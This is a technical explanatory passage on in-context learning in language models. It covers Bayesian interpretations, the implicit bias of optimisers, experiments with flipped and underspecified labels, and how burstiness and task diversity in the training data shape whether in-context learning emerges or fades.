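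Decision theory has more serious versions of this result, known as complete class theorems. *Observing the Observer (I)*, a paper on modelling how people learn and decide, concludes from them that any observed decisions are optimal under some combination of prior and loss function. For sequence prediction, *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (2020) proved that, for any set of possible data sources and any predictor, some Bayesian predictor with a prior over a countable set of hypotheses does at least as well by the paper's worst-case measure.

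The label "Bayesian" is more informative if the hypotheses are restricted, as they are in the martingale test of language models. *Things Bayes can't do* (2016) found that when the data come from outside a fixed set of hypotheses, there are cases where every possible prior leads to predictions far worse than the best achievable. Neuroscientists have had a similar argument about people. *The myth of the Bayesian brain* objects that researchers can adjust priors after the fact to fit nearly any result, though it accepts that Bayesian models can be useful descriptions of behaviour.

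The Bayesian account is still useful, because pretraining pushes a model towards the Bayesian predictor for its training tasks. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) calls the remaining shortfall the "Bayes gap". This gap is an average over prompts like those in pretraining, so a small gap is only weak evidence that the model is close to the Bayesian predictor on unusual prompts.

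The prior also matters less as examples accumulate. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021), Xie and colleagues proved that, with unlimited examples, the predictor finds the right concept if the alternatives are distinct enough. In the regression problem, one more example is enough. If (1, −1) has the label 0, only (1, 1) fits, so the preconditioner makes no difference after convergence. Prompts in ordinary language usually have few examples and many rules that fit them, so the prior matters much more there.

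### Ordinary gradient descent is hard to predict too

A developer who fine-tunes a model has the complete training code and can inspect every weight, but mathematicians can derive how the training will generalise only in fairly simple cases. They call training's tendency to favour some solutions over others an implicit bias, because the loss doesn't specify it.

In linear regression with more coefficients than examples, gradient descent from zero finds the perfect fit with the smallest Euclidean norm, which was (1, 1) in the example above. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) analyses linear classification when some boundary separates the two classes perfectly. Making the weights larger then always reduces the logistic loss, so they grow forever. The paper proves that their direction nevertheless converges to the maximum-margin direction,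 whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest examples. Each example's contribution to the gradient shrinks exponentially as its classification becomes more confident, so eventually only the examples closest to the boundary matter.

This happens very slowly. The distance to the maximum-margin direction typically shrinks in proportion to $1/\log t$ after $t$ steps, so halving the distance left after a thousand steps means training for a million. The loss falls much faster, roughly as $1/t$. A developer who stops when the loss looks negligible may therefore have a classifier that is still some way from the maximum-margin one.

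Changing the optimiser changes the result. Suppose the weights start at zero and the only training example is (3, 1), with a positive label. Gradient descent produces weights in the direction (3, 1). Adam, a standard optimiser for language models, divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient, so both weights grow at the same rate and the direction is (1, 1). For the input (1, −2), the gradient descent weights give 3 − 2 = 1, which is positive, and the Adam weights give 1 − 2 = −1, which is negative.

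*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) extended this to a class of deep networks. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by a constant multiplies its output by a fixed power of that constant. For smooth networks of this type, Adam is biased towards a large margin relative to the largest single weight, whereas gradient descent is biased towards a large margin relative to the length of the weight vector. Muon, a newer optimiser, favours a different margin, based on the weight matrices. The proofs assume that the learning rate decays suitably and that the direction of the weights converges, and they omit the small constant that Adam normally adds to avoid dividing by zero.

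For deep networks, though, these theorems don't guarantee the maximum margin. They show that training approaches a point satisfying the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions. Every optimum in this problem satisfies them, but as Vardi points out, so can a point that isn't even a local optimum. In 2022 Vardi also described networks with residual connections (shortcuts around layers, which transformers have) as poorly understood. Cai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks*, have since extended the result to many nearly homogeneous networks, including some with residual connections, provided the loss is already small enough.

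Regression with non-linear networks is harder still. For a single neuron that outputs zero whenever its weighted sum is negative, Vardi describes a proof that no useful formula for scoring the weights can identify which perfect fit gradient descent will reach, although the resulting weights are at most twice as long as the shortest ones that fit. The scale of the starting weights can also matter. In one simple type of network, very small starting weights lead to the solution with the smallest sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and very large ones lead to the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm. For the input (3, 1) with label 6, these solutions are (2, 0) and (1.8, 0.6) respectively, so only the latter uses the second input.

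Many of these results describe a network's weights, and finding out what those weights imply about its answers takes further work. Each result also depends on its own assumptions. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives the example of theorems about very wide networks whose features barely change during training. These theorems may explain why training converges, but not how a network learns its features.

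### A learner that training produced

When a model learns in context, the training code is an outer learner that has produced an inner one. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term mesa-optimisation for cases where the inner learner is itself an optimiser. A network whose layers take gradient steps on the errors in its prompt would be an example. An induction head can learn from context by copying, but it doesn't optimise anything in this sense.

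Nobody writes the inner learner's code, and several inner learners may do equally well in pretraining. Suppose every pretraining prompt had at least two examples, enough to determine both coefficients. A network that ran plain gradient descent to convergence would then give the same answers as one that used diag(9, 1), so they would have the same pretraining loss. If a user later gave each network a single example, one would answer 1 and the other 1.8.

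Which of these networks a developer ends up with depends on the implicit bias of the outer training, which includes the effects of the optimiser, the starting weights and the architecture. Deriving the inner learner's preferences from first principles would therefore require working out the implicit bias of training a large transformer, and mathematicians have solved that problem only for much simpler networks.

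*Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) analysed a small part of this process. In a single attention head, a gradient step raises a token's attention score if using that token would reduce the error by more than the average of the tokens in use. The change is proportional to the attention the token already gets. The token's value vector also moves in the direction that helps the positions attending to it, so the head tends to use the token even more. If the same happens in large models, small differences in the starting weights could affect which inner learner develops.

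The architecture also limits which inner learners are possible. In experiments that Agarwal and colleagues summarise, transformers could accumulate evidence about a fixed quantity, track a changing one, and look up stored items by their content. LSTMs, an older type of network, could do only the first.

### Working out the prior

If the preferences are in the prior, one solution is to estimate the prior from the model's behaviour. A single prediction isn't enough, because a model that gives a coin a 50% chance of heads may have learned either that all coins are fair, or that half of them have two heads and half have two tails. But if the model generates a thousand flips, adding each one to its context, about half will be heads in the first case, and all of them will be the same in the second.

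*What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) applies this idea, known as predictive Monte Carlo, to small transformers. A Bayes-filtered transformer is one trained on sequences made by drawing a hidden task from a prior and then generating data from that task. The researchers start with an empty prompt, let the transformer generate a long sequence, and estimate the task from that sequence. For coin flips the estimate is the share of heads, and for regression it is the coefficients that best fit the generated data. Repeating this many times gives a sample from the model's prior. Starting from a prompt with examples instead gives a sample from its posterior, which is its distribution over tasks after seeing the examples.

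When a transformer was trained on coins whose probability of heads was equally likely to take any value, both samples closely matched the exact answers. In the posterior test, the prompt had 32 flips, five of them heads.

Aswadi and colleagues also show why comparing average predictions can mislead. After the example (1, 1) with label 1, a normal prior and a prior under which each coefficient is probably close to zero but occasionally large both give average coefficients of (0.5, 0.5). Both therefore give an average prediction of 0 for the query (1, −1). But the normal prior puts most of the probability near 0, while the other prior gives two separate peaks, one for each coefficient that might be responsible for the label.

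Aswadi and colleagues then tested transformers on regression, draws of coloured balls from urns, and Markov chains, in which each symbol depends on the one before. When the training data contained only four or eight tasks, the recovered priors matched those tasks, and the recovered posteriors matched the exact ones on prompts from those tasks. However, on regression prompts from new tasks, the recovered posterior matched neither the one based on the training tasks nor the one based on the wider population of tasks. They could not tell whether the transformer was doing something else on these unfamiliar prompts or the method had stopped working. Unfortunately, an estimate of the prior would be most useful on unfamiliar prompts.

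The method is only valid if the model's generated data eventually behave as if they came from one fixed task, and nobody has a practical way to check this. Researchers tried with TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions from tables, but the tests needed so many samples that the results were inconclusive. Nobody knows whether the method works for language models either. One obstacle is that it needs a formula for identifying the task from the generated data, and essays and conversations have no obvious equivalent of the share of heads in coin flips.

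In simple enough models, it is possible to derive the preferences from the training data instead. For a single layer of linear attention, Ahn and colleagues proved that the best preconditioner is diagonal when the inputs are normal and independent of each other, with entries

$$a_i = \frac{1}{\frac{n+1}{n}\lambda_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_k \lambda_k}$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the variance of input $i$ during training, $n$ is the number of examples in each prompt, and the coefficients each have a variance of 1. Suppose training used one example per prompt and two inputs with a variance of 1. Both entries are then 1/4, and after our example (1, 1) with label 2, the layer predicts 0.5 for the query (1, 0). If the first input's variance in training were 9 instead, its entry would be 1/28 and the prediction would fall to about 0.07. The layer takes only one step and the matrix also has to correct for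 the size of the inputs, so these entries are not a prior covariance.

The formula gives the layer's answer to any prompt, including prompts unlike its training data. But for models with more layers, Ahn and colleagues mostly proved results about critical points, and training may not reach those points. Language models are much harder to analyse. In the study of hidden Markov sequences, no known method matched the pretrained models in every case, so there is no agreed algorithm to generalise from. Researchers can still test directly how a language model generalises, by writing prompts whose examples fit two rules and recording which rule the model follows.

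## What preferences does in-context learning show when it is measured?

Suppose a prompt contains 16 labelled reviews. Eight praise a film and are labelled 1, and eight complain about a restaurant and are labelled 0. Either sentiment or topic could explain all the labels. The model then gets a review that praises a restaurant. It will answer 1 if it follows sentiment and 0 if it follows topic.

| Review | Where it appears | Label by sentiment | Label by topic |
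|---|---|---|---|
| Praises a film | Prompt | 1 | 1 |
| Complains about a restaurant | Prompt | 0 | 0 |
| Praises a restaurant | Test | 1 | 0 |
| Complains about a film | Test | 0 | 1 |

### Counting the choices

This example comes from Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*. The method starts with two rules, $h_1$ and $h_2$, that each give a text the label 0 or 1. The prompt contains only texts on which the rules agree, and the test contains only texts on which they disagree. If $f(x)$ is the model's answer for text $x$, its accuracy on a rule $h$ is the share of test answers that match that rule:

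$$h\text{-accuracy} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{test}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{test}}} \mathbb{1}[f(x) = h(x)]$$

Suppose the test has 600 reviews that praise restaurants and 600 that complain about films. If the model answers 1 for 540 of the first group and 0 for 510 of the second, it has followed sentiment 1,050 times out of 1,200. Its accuracy is 87.5% on sentiment and 12.5% on topic. The two accuracies always add up to 100%.

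The test has to be balanced because models often favour one label whatever the text. A model that always answered 1 would score 50% on both rules here, so this habit wouldn't look like a preference for either rule. But a score near 50% could also mean that the model gives the two features equal weight, or that it can't detect either of them.

Si and colleagues ran the test in January 2023 on two versions of GPT-3: davinci, the base model, and text-davinci-002, which had further training to follow instructions. Each prompt had 16 examples in random order. The researchers also corrected for each model's general leaning towards one label. They paired the usual task for each dataset with several alternatives:

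| Usual task | Alternatives |
|---|---|
| Is the review positive? | Film or restaurant, length, final punctuation, capital letters, whether it contains "food" or "nice" |
| Is the comment toxic? | The gender, sexuality, religion or race it mentions, length, capital letters |
| Does the first sentence imply the second? | Genre, shared words, length, negation |
| Is the answer to the question yes? | Question word, question structure, shared words, length of the passage |

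Davinci and text-davinci-002 both strongly favoured sentiment over its alternatives, but neither had a clear preference on the toxic comments. They differed on the sentence pairs. When the alternative to implication was whether a text came from a government document or from fiction, davinci followed genre 87.9% of the time and text-davinci-002 only 28.7%. Si and colleagues suggest that instruction training may have included similar tasks, but the models' pretraining data also differed.

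Preferences also show up when the answer is a number. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that GPT-3 favours functions that rise steadily with their input, and that examples can shift this preference.

### Changing the preference

A user who wants the model to classify by topic can say so. Si and colleagues tried four changes to the prompt: an instruction, meaningful labels (such as "short" and "long" instead of 0 and 1), an explanation after each example, and new examples that fit only the intended rule. Text-davinci-002 averaged 30.5% accuracy on the alternative rules before these changes, and each change raised that by 21 to 34 points. Instructions did not help davinci, whose average fell by 2.4 points.

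The averages hide large differences between features. For text-davinci-002 on the implication task, the best change for each alternative gave these results:

| Alternative rule | Accuracy before | Best change | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government or fiction | 28.7% | Meaningful labels | 95.5% |
| Government or telephone | 39.5% | Meaningful labels | 97.7% |
| Negation | 34.7% | Instruction | 63.4% |
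| Length | 27.3% | Explanations | 53.8% |
| Shared words | 39.2% | New examples | 51.9% |

The last row is the most surprising. The researchers had replaced half the examples, so the shared-words rule fitted all 16 and the implication rule fitted only eight. A learner that kept only rules consistent with its data would have dropped implication. Zhao distinguishes prompts that lack the necessary evidence from models that fail to use it, and here the prompt contained the evidence. The model may have kept favouring implication, or it may have been bad at detecting shared words.

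### Do the labels matter at all?

A year earlier, *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) had reported that models barely use the labels in their examples. Min and colleagues gave six language models 16 examples from each of up to 26 datasets. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered performance by only 0 to 5 points. Other changes usually lowered it more. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups, and replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted labels in the usual way. Min and colleagues concluded that the examples mainly show a model which labels are possible, what the texts look like and what format to use. This fits the idea that models recognise a task they already know.

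Random labels are a mild test, though, because in a task with two labels about half of them are still right. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) flipped every label, so that positive reviews were labelled "negative" and negative reviews "positive". They scored answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the prompt would score well below 50%. Accuracy for text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, compared with the 9.7% it would have scored if it had reversed every answer. The original GPT-3 models fell only to about chance, and smaller models hardly changed. Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override what labels normally mean emerges with scale.

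They also found that instruction training made flipped labels harder to follow. PaLM, a Google model, fell as low as 31% with flipped labels, while its instruction-trained version, Flan-PaLM, never fell clearly below chance. Later training can partly reverse the effect. Symbol tuning fine-tunes a model on prompts whose labels are arbitrary symbols, so it has to learn their meaning from the examples. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) found that this raised Flan-PaLM's ability to follow flipped labels by 26.5 to 34 points on average, although the training included no flipped labels.

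Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, disagreed with both groups. Min and colleagues had scored only the final answers, which can stay the same even when a model becomes much less confident. If the probability of the right label drops from 95% to 60%, accuracy doesn't change, but the log-likelihood falls by 0.46. Kossen and colleagues measured log-likelihood for Llama and Falcon models on nine tasks, with as many examples as would fit in the prompt. When a model could do the task, random labels nearly always made its predictions worse. For the largest Llama 2 model, they lowered the log-likelihood by 0.51 on film reviews and 0.80 on news articles.

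They also built a task that no model could have seen in training, in which the model had to identify which of two of the paper's authors had written a private message. All but one of the models they tried beat chance. Recognition alone can't explain that result, because the models could not have learned either person's writing style in advance.

Kossen and colleagues found that even fairly small models could learn from flipped labels, giving the reversed answers more often than chance. But the models remained less certain than with normal labels, and adding more examples eventually stopped narrowing the gap. The researchers concluded that examples can't fully overcome preferences from pretraining. This is compatible with the large drop that Wei and colleagues measured, since a model can reverse most of its answers and still be unsure of them. The plateau may depend on prompt length. *In-Context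 Fixation* (Liu, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues in which far more examples did overcome such biases.

The order of examples also affects predictions. When Kossen and colleagues switched between normal and flipped labels halfway through a prompt, in either direction, the predictions leaned towards the labels that came later. They point out that this matters for safety, because instructions in a prompt may fail to override a tendency from pretraining, and later text from a user may override the instructions.

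Newer experiments mostly find that both the prompt and pretraining influence a model's answers. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, gave Llama 3.1 8B eight film reviews with flipped labels. Its accuracy fell from 92.5% to 47.4%, so about half of its answers followed the prompt. The paper's main result, that models never override the meaning of labels, follows from how it defines an override: an answer must match both the true label and the flipped one, which is impossible with two labels. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that all its models, including some without attention, could learn flipped labels on tasks that depend more on the text in the prompt than on background knowledge.

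Liu tested what happens when every example has the same label. In one task, the model reads a description and answers "dog" or "cat". With eight examples all labelled "cat", six models were right about dogs at most 12% of the time, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced. Qwen3-8B got 42% right when seven of the eight labels were "cat", and none right when all eight were. In the middle layers of a small Llama model, the right answer was ahead almost every time, but later layers replaced it. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) found similar failures in models that write by refining a whole passage instead of adding one token at a time.

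Liu then replaced the labels with a mixture of five nonsense words. The models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those five words and less than 0.2% on "dog". Liu argues that this contradicts Bayesian accounts, because a learner should infer nothing about the task from varied nonsense, but that seems too strong. In most text that looks like a list of labelled examples, the next label is one that has already appeared, so a Bayesian learner trained on such text would expect a repeated label here too. The result better supports Min and colleagues' finding that models learn from examples which answers are possible. The largest model in Liu's study has eight billion parameters, so the failure may be weaker in the leading models of 2026.

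### A preference for simple rules

Sentiment and word meanings are particular preferences. Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*, argue that next-token training also creates a general one, for simple rules. Their argument is about compression. A predictor that gives an item probability $p$ can encode it in $-\log_2 p$ bits, so an item with a probability of one half costs one bit. Prequential coding goes through a dataset in order and lets the learner update after each item. The total cost is

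$$L_{\text{preq}}(D; T) = \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} -\log_2 p_{T(d_1, \ldots, d_i)}(d_{i+1})$$

where $T$ is the learner and $T(d_1, \ldots, d_i)$ is the model it has fitted to the first $i$ items.

For example, if four coin flips all land heads, a learner that always gives heads a 50% chance has a total log loss of four bits. A second learner starts at 1/2 and moves to 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5 as the heads arrive. These probabilities multiply to 1/5, so its loss is only 2.3 bits. If the flips are head, tail, tail, head, the second learner's loss is 4.9 bits. It does well when the flips have a pattern it can pick up quickly.

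A short total code requires good predictions early on, when there is little data. A learner that fits an elaborate rule to the first few items will usually predict the next one badly, which lengthens the code. In a language model, the network is the learner, and its activations after $i$ items hold the fitted model. The total code length is then the summed next-token loss, apart from the base of the logarithm.

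That equality holds, but it doesn't determine which rules count as simple. A network that had memorised a complicated rule could encode data from that rule in few bits, because the code length excludes the bits needed to describe the network itself. Elmoznino and colleagues answer that training on many different tasks prevents the network from memorising each one. Even so, the rule that gives the shortest code, like the prior, depends on which tasks were common in training, and people might not call that rule simple.

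Experiments on small transformers trained on artificial tasks support the argument. Elmoznino and colleagues trained one transformer to predict labels for new inputs, as usual, and another to predict labels for inputs already in the prompt. With few examples, the first generalised better, and the second fitted noisy points with polynomials of unnecessarily high degree. With many examples, they did equally well.

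GPT-4, by contrast, did poorly on a version of Mastermind, a game in which players work out a hidden code from feedback on their guesses. It predicted the feedback on new guesses worse than a small transformer trained on the game, and worse than a baseline that only counted how often each kind of feedback had appeared. Like the Bayes gap, the code length that pretraining minimises is an average over the pretraining tasks, so a short code length there doesn't guarantee good predictions on unfamiliar tasks.

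Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *In-Context Occam's Razor*. Using Markov chains and linear regression, they gave trained transformers data that both a simple and a complex kind of rule could explain, and the transformers consistently chose the simplest kind that could explain the data. Bayes' rule explains why. If a simple kind of rule can produce four datasets with equal probability and a complex kind can produce 64, any dataset that both can produce is 16 times as likely under the simple one. Deora and colleagues found a similar preference in GPT-4 on Boolean functions, so its failure at Mastermind doesn't mean that it lacks the preference everywhere. In *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025), examples noticeably helped models find simple explanations only when the examples were as complex as the test problems.

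### How well do models learn unfamiliar rules?

de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, a paper revised in February 2026, tried to remove the help that models get from familiar words. The nine tasks used artificial strings, mazes and similar data. One asked whether a binary string had an even number of zeros, and another whether a string contained "abcabb". Four models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE) made 1.89 million predictions each, with up to 100 examples per prompt. De Wynter deliberately mislabelled 5% of the data, so a model that had learned the rule would score about 95%.

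The models' accuracy typically peaked at 50 to 100 examples, many more than people usually put in a prompt. With the best prompt for each task, accuracy averaged 94% on finding "abcabb", 80% on counting zeros and 63% on checking a path through a maze. Accuracy on "abcabb" and the maze differed by 31 points, although a simple machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve both. A small neural network reached 95% on counting zeros, but it had the advantage of training on 2,000 examples.

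When De Wynter replaced the instructions with random words, accuracy still came close to that of the normal prompts once there were enough examples. Shuffling the examples also made little difference, unlike in the news experiment by Shen and colleagues, which used only eight examples. But accuracy fell as the test strings became less like the examples. The decline was more than three times as steep for prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning as for prompts with examples alone, even though step-by-step prompts gave the best results on several tasks.

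De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is learning in the mathematical sense, but not a robust form of it, because models rely on regularities in the prompt that don't always hold elsewhere. The standard is demanding, since a learner must keep its error low on any distribution of test cases. The simpler baselines also got worse on shifted data in every task except counting zeros. De Wynter left out models with built-in reasoning because their reasoning steps can't be controlled, but expects them to score higher and still have the same trouble with unfamiliar data.

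## How does training data decide whether a model learns from its context?

A model can store a common fact in its weights, or it can look for the answer in the context each time. As with sentiment and topic in the labelled reviews, we can tell which method the model uses only from test cases where the two give different answers.

Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained a 12-layer transformer on images from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters, each drawn by 20 people. The network saw eight images, each followed by a number labelling its character, and then had to predict the label of a ninth image, the query. A character normally kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorise it. In some sequences, which the researchers call bursty, the query's character also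 appeared three times among the eight examples, so the network could copy the label from there instead.

After training, two probes separated the methods:

| Probe | Examples before the query | How to get the answer | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context | Two new characters, four images each, labelled 0 and 1 at random | Read it from the examples | 1 in 2 |
| In-weights | Eight other characters with their usual labels | Remember it from training | Usually 1 in 1,600 |

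### Bursts, rare items and changing labels

Ordinary text is bursty too. A surname may be missing from a thousand news articles and then appear ten times in one. When Chan and colleagues made more of the training sequences bursty, in-context learning improved and in-weights learning got worse.

Raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 had the same effect, as did raising it further to 12,800 by rotating and flipping the images. This was only partly because each character came up less often. Even after seeing each character the same number of times, the network trained on 1,600 characters was much slower to memorise the labels. In-context learning needed both burstiness and a large number of characters.

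Less dependable labels also improved in-context learning. In one experiment, each character had several possible labels but kept the same one within a sequence, much as "bank" usually keeps one meaning within an article. In another, the researchers varied how much the images of a character differed. More variation makes a character harder to recognise, but it improved in-context learning because it hurt memorisation more.

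None of these networks was good at both kinds of learning, but large language models are. The difference may arise because some words are much more common than others. In a Zipfian distribution, the item with rank $r$ has a probability proportional to $1/r^\alpha$. With 12,800 characters and $\alpha = 1$, the most common character makes up about 10% of the data and the top ten about 29%. With $\alpha = 2$, these shares are 61% and 94%. Chan and colleagues found that networks trained with $\alpha = 0$, where all characters are equally common, learned only from context, while those trained on strongly skewed data memorised characters. At $\alpha = 1$, roughly the value for natural languages, one network memorised the ten most common characters and still learned new ones from context. The best value of $\alpha$ may differ in other training set-ups.

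The data alone weren't enough. Two older types of network, including LSTMs, never beat chance on the in-context probe, even with the same data and number of parameters.

### How many tasks are enough?

In linear regression, researchers can compare a network with the best possible predictor. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) drew $M$ tasks, each a set of coefficients from a normal distribution, and then trained only on those tasks. Each input had eight numbers, each prompt had up to 16 examples, and the label noise had a variance $\sigma^2$ of 0.25.

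A learner that knows only the $M$ training tasks should weight each task by how well it fits the prompt:

$$\hat{w}_M = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\, w^{(i)}, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j \big(y_j - w^{(i)} \cdot x_j\big)^2\Big)$$

A learner that is ready for any task from the normal distribution should use ridge regression:

$$\hat{w}_{\text{ridge}} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top y$$

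Here the rows of $X$ are the inputs in the prompt, and $y$ holds their labels. Both are Bayesian predictors, but with different priors.

Suppose training used only two tasks, with coefficients (2, 0) and (0, 1). A prompt gives the input (1, 1) with label 2. The first task fits perfectly and the second misses by 1, so their weights are 0.88 and 0.12. For the query (1, 0), the learner that averages the two tasks by these weights predicts 1.76, and ridge regression predicts 0.89. Now suppose the prompt comes from a new task with coefficients (1, 1). With more examples, ridge regression approaches (1, 1). The other learner uses the examples only to choose between its two training tasks, so it settles on (0, 1), the closer one, and predicts 0 for the same query, whose answer is 1.

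With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers matched the learner that knows only those tasks. With more tasks, they behaved more like ridge regression and did much better on new tasks. Raventós and colleagues also increased the amount of training while keeping the number of tasks fixed. Below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, extra training generally made the transformers behave more like the learner that knows only the training tasks. Above the threshold, it made them behave more like ridge regression.

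This is surprising because ridge regression has a higher loss on the training tasks. In the standard run, a transformer trained on 32,768 tasks saw each one about 3,900 times, so it had ample opportunity to learn them individually. Yet it learned a broader prior that suited tasks it had never seen, rather than matching the Bayesian predictor for the training tasks. Imprecise memory doesn't fully explain the result, because the transformer also outperformed a version of that predictor whose prior was blurred around each training task by whatever amount worked best on new tasks.

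The threshold depends on the network as well as the data. A smaller transformer crossed it between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and giving it more layers or longer activation vectors raised its threshold. A larger network may therefore need more diverse data before it stops relying on familiar tasks. Penalising large weights lowered the threshold, with some loss of accuracy. Doubling the length of each input, from 8 to 16 and then to 32 numbers, only doubled the threshold each time, although the space of possible tasks grows exponentially with input length. There is no agreed way to count the tasks in a collection of web pages, so developers can't use these numbers to decide how diverse a language model's training data should be.

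### In-context learning can fade

Chan and colleagues stopped training after 500,000 steps, but Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) continued for up to 50 million in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. Every training sequence was bursty, so copying from the context would always have worked. Even so, accuracy on the in-context probe rose and then declined, while the training loss kept falling. The same pattern appeared in regression, where small transformers that Raventós and colleagues trained below the threshold first approached ridge regression and later moved away from it.

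Singh and colleagues trained one network on 12,800 characters with 20 images each and another on 1,600 characters with 160 images each, so both had 256,000 images. In-context learning peaked higher and declined more slowly with 12,800 characters. Moderate Zipfian skew delayed the decline, and penalising large weights seemed to prevent it. Making the network deeper had no consistent effect. Developers often train small language models for unusually long because small models are cheap to run, and Singh and colleagues warn that these models could lose in-context learning as a result. The decline could be much slower on ordinary text, though, because it has far more variety than a fixed set of labelled characters.

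Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, found what replaces in-context learning in a two-layer transformer given only two labelled images before the query. Suppose character X had label 24 in training and character Y had label 25, and a test swaps these labels in the examples and uses X as the query. A network that copies from the examples outputs 25, and one that relies on its weights outputs 24. The transformer first output 25 and later switched to 24. But the final network barely beat chance when neither example had the right label, so it was using its weights to choose among the labels in the context, a hybrid of the two methods.

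This hybrid reused part of the mechanism for in-context learning. During the switch, the first-layer heads stopped supplying the previous-token information that induction heads need and attended to their own position instead. The second layer, which contains the induction heads, hardly changed. When the researchers put the second layer from the end of training into earlier versions of the network, the versions from after the first phase of training behaved almost the same as before.

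The researchers then trained a new network on sequences with random labels, which only in-context learning can solve. It learned very slowly, but it learned quickly when they gave it the second layer of the finished hybrid network. In-context learning had therefore developed faster on the original data because the hybrid was also possible there. However, a network that had already fully learned the hybrid never developed in-context learning when they switched it to the original data. The researchers call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition".

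A small mathematical model reproduces the rise and fall:

$$\mathcal{L} = (L_{\text{context}} + \mu)\,L_{\text{hybrid}} + \alpha \lVert a \rVert^2 \lVert d \rVert^2$$

The vector $a$ stands for the part that only in-context learning uses, and $d$ for the part that only the hybrid uses. Both strategies also use shared vectors, which don't appear in the last term. Since $d$ contains more numbers than $a$, it takes longer to learn, so in-context learning emerges first. If $\mu$ is positive, some loss remains even when $L_{\text{context}}$ reaches zero, so training continues to improve the hybrid. The last term penalises having both $a$ and $d$, and eventually drives $a$ back to zero.

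If $\mu$ is zero, in-context learning can remove the loss without the hybrid, and the model predicts that in-context learning will last. To test this, Singh and colleagues made the matching image in the context identical to the query, which makes copying as reliable as memory. In-context learning then persisted in the two-layer network and showed no sign of declining in a 12-layer one.

### Fit against complexity

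Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain both the threshold and the fading with one trade-off. They trained transformers on regression, image-like classification and draws of coloured balls from urns. In each case they compared the network with a memorising predictor, whose prior contains only the training tasks, and a generalising predictor, whose prior is the distribution those tasks came from. The account treats the network's output as a weighted average of the two. In outline, the weights follow

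$$\log \frac{P(\text{memorising})}{P(\text{generalising})} \approx c(N)\,\Delta L - \Delta K$$

where $\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is on the training tasks, $\Delta K$ is how much more complex it is, and $c(N)$ grows with the number of training steps $N$. Early in training, complexity matters most, so the generalising predictor has the advantage unless there are few tasks to store. Later, the better fit of the memorising predictor can outweigh its complexity.

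An example with invented numbers shows why task diversity delays the switch to memorising. If $\Delta K$ is 100 and $\Delta L$ is 0.01, the switch happens once $c(N)$ passes 10,000. Doubling the number of tasks gives the memorising predictor more to store and makes the two predictors more alike. If that raises $\Delta K$ to 200 and lowers $\Delta L$ to 0.005, the switch happens once $c(N)$ passes 40,000. Wurgaft and colleagues predicted that the delay would grow faster than the number of tasks, and their experiments confirmed it.

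With three fitted parameters and no information about the weights, the formula predicted the networks' outputs almost perfectly throughout training, even in conditions not used for fitting. It would also explain why in-context learning lasted when the images were identical, since memorising then improves the fit little or not at all. But the researchers have to supply both predictors themselves, which nobody could do for ordinary text. The formula also leaves out the shared parts that Singh and colleagues found, so it is better at describing which strategy the network ends up using than at explaining how the network builds one.

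### Why some networks never switch back

Raventós and colleagues quadrupled the training of networks above the threshold and saw no switch to memorising. On the simplest reading of this trade-off, memorising should always win eventually, because it fits the training tasks better. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains over ten symbols and found evidence of two thresholds with different causes.

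The networks began by counting how often each symbol had appeared. With few chains, they then memorised the chains, using information pooled from the sequence to identify the current chain and retrieving its probabilities from the weights. With many chains, they abruptly developed an induction circuit, which estimates from the prompt how often each symbol follows the current one and therefore works on new chains too. The lower threshold depends on which method develops first. Above it, the induction circuit takes about the same time to form however many chains there are, and it forms before memorisation does.

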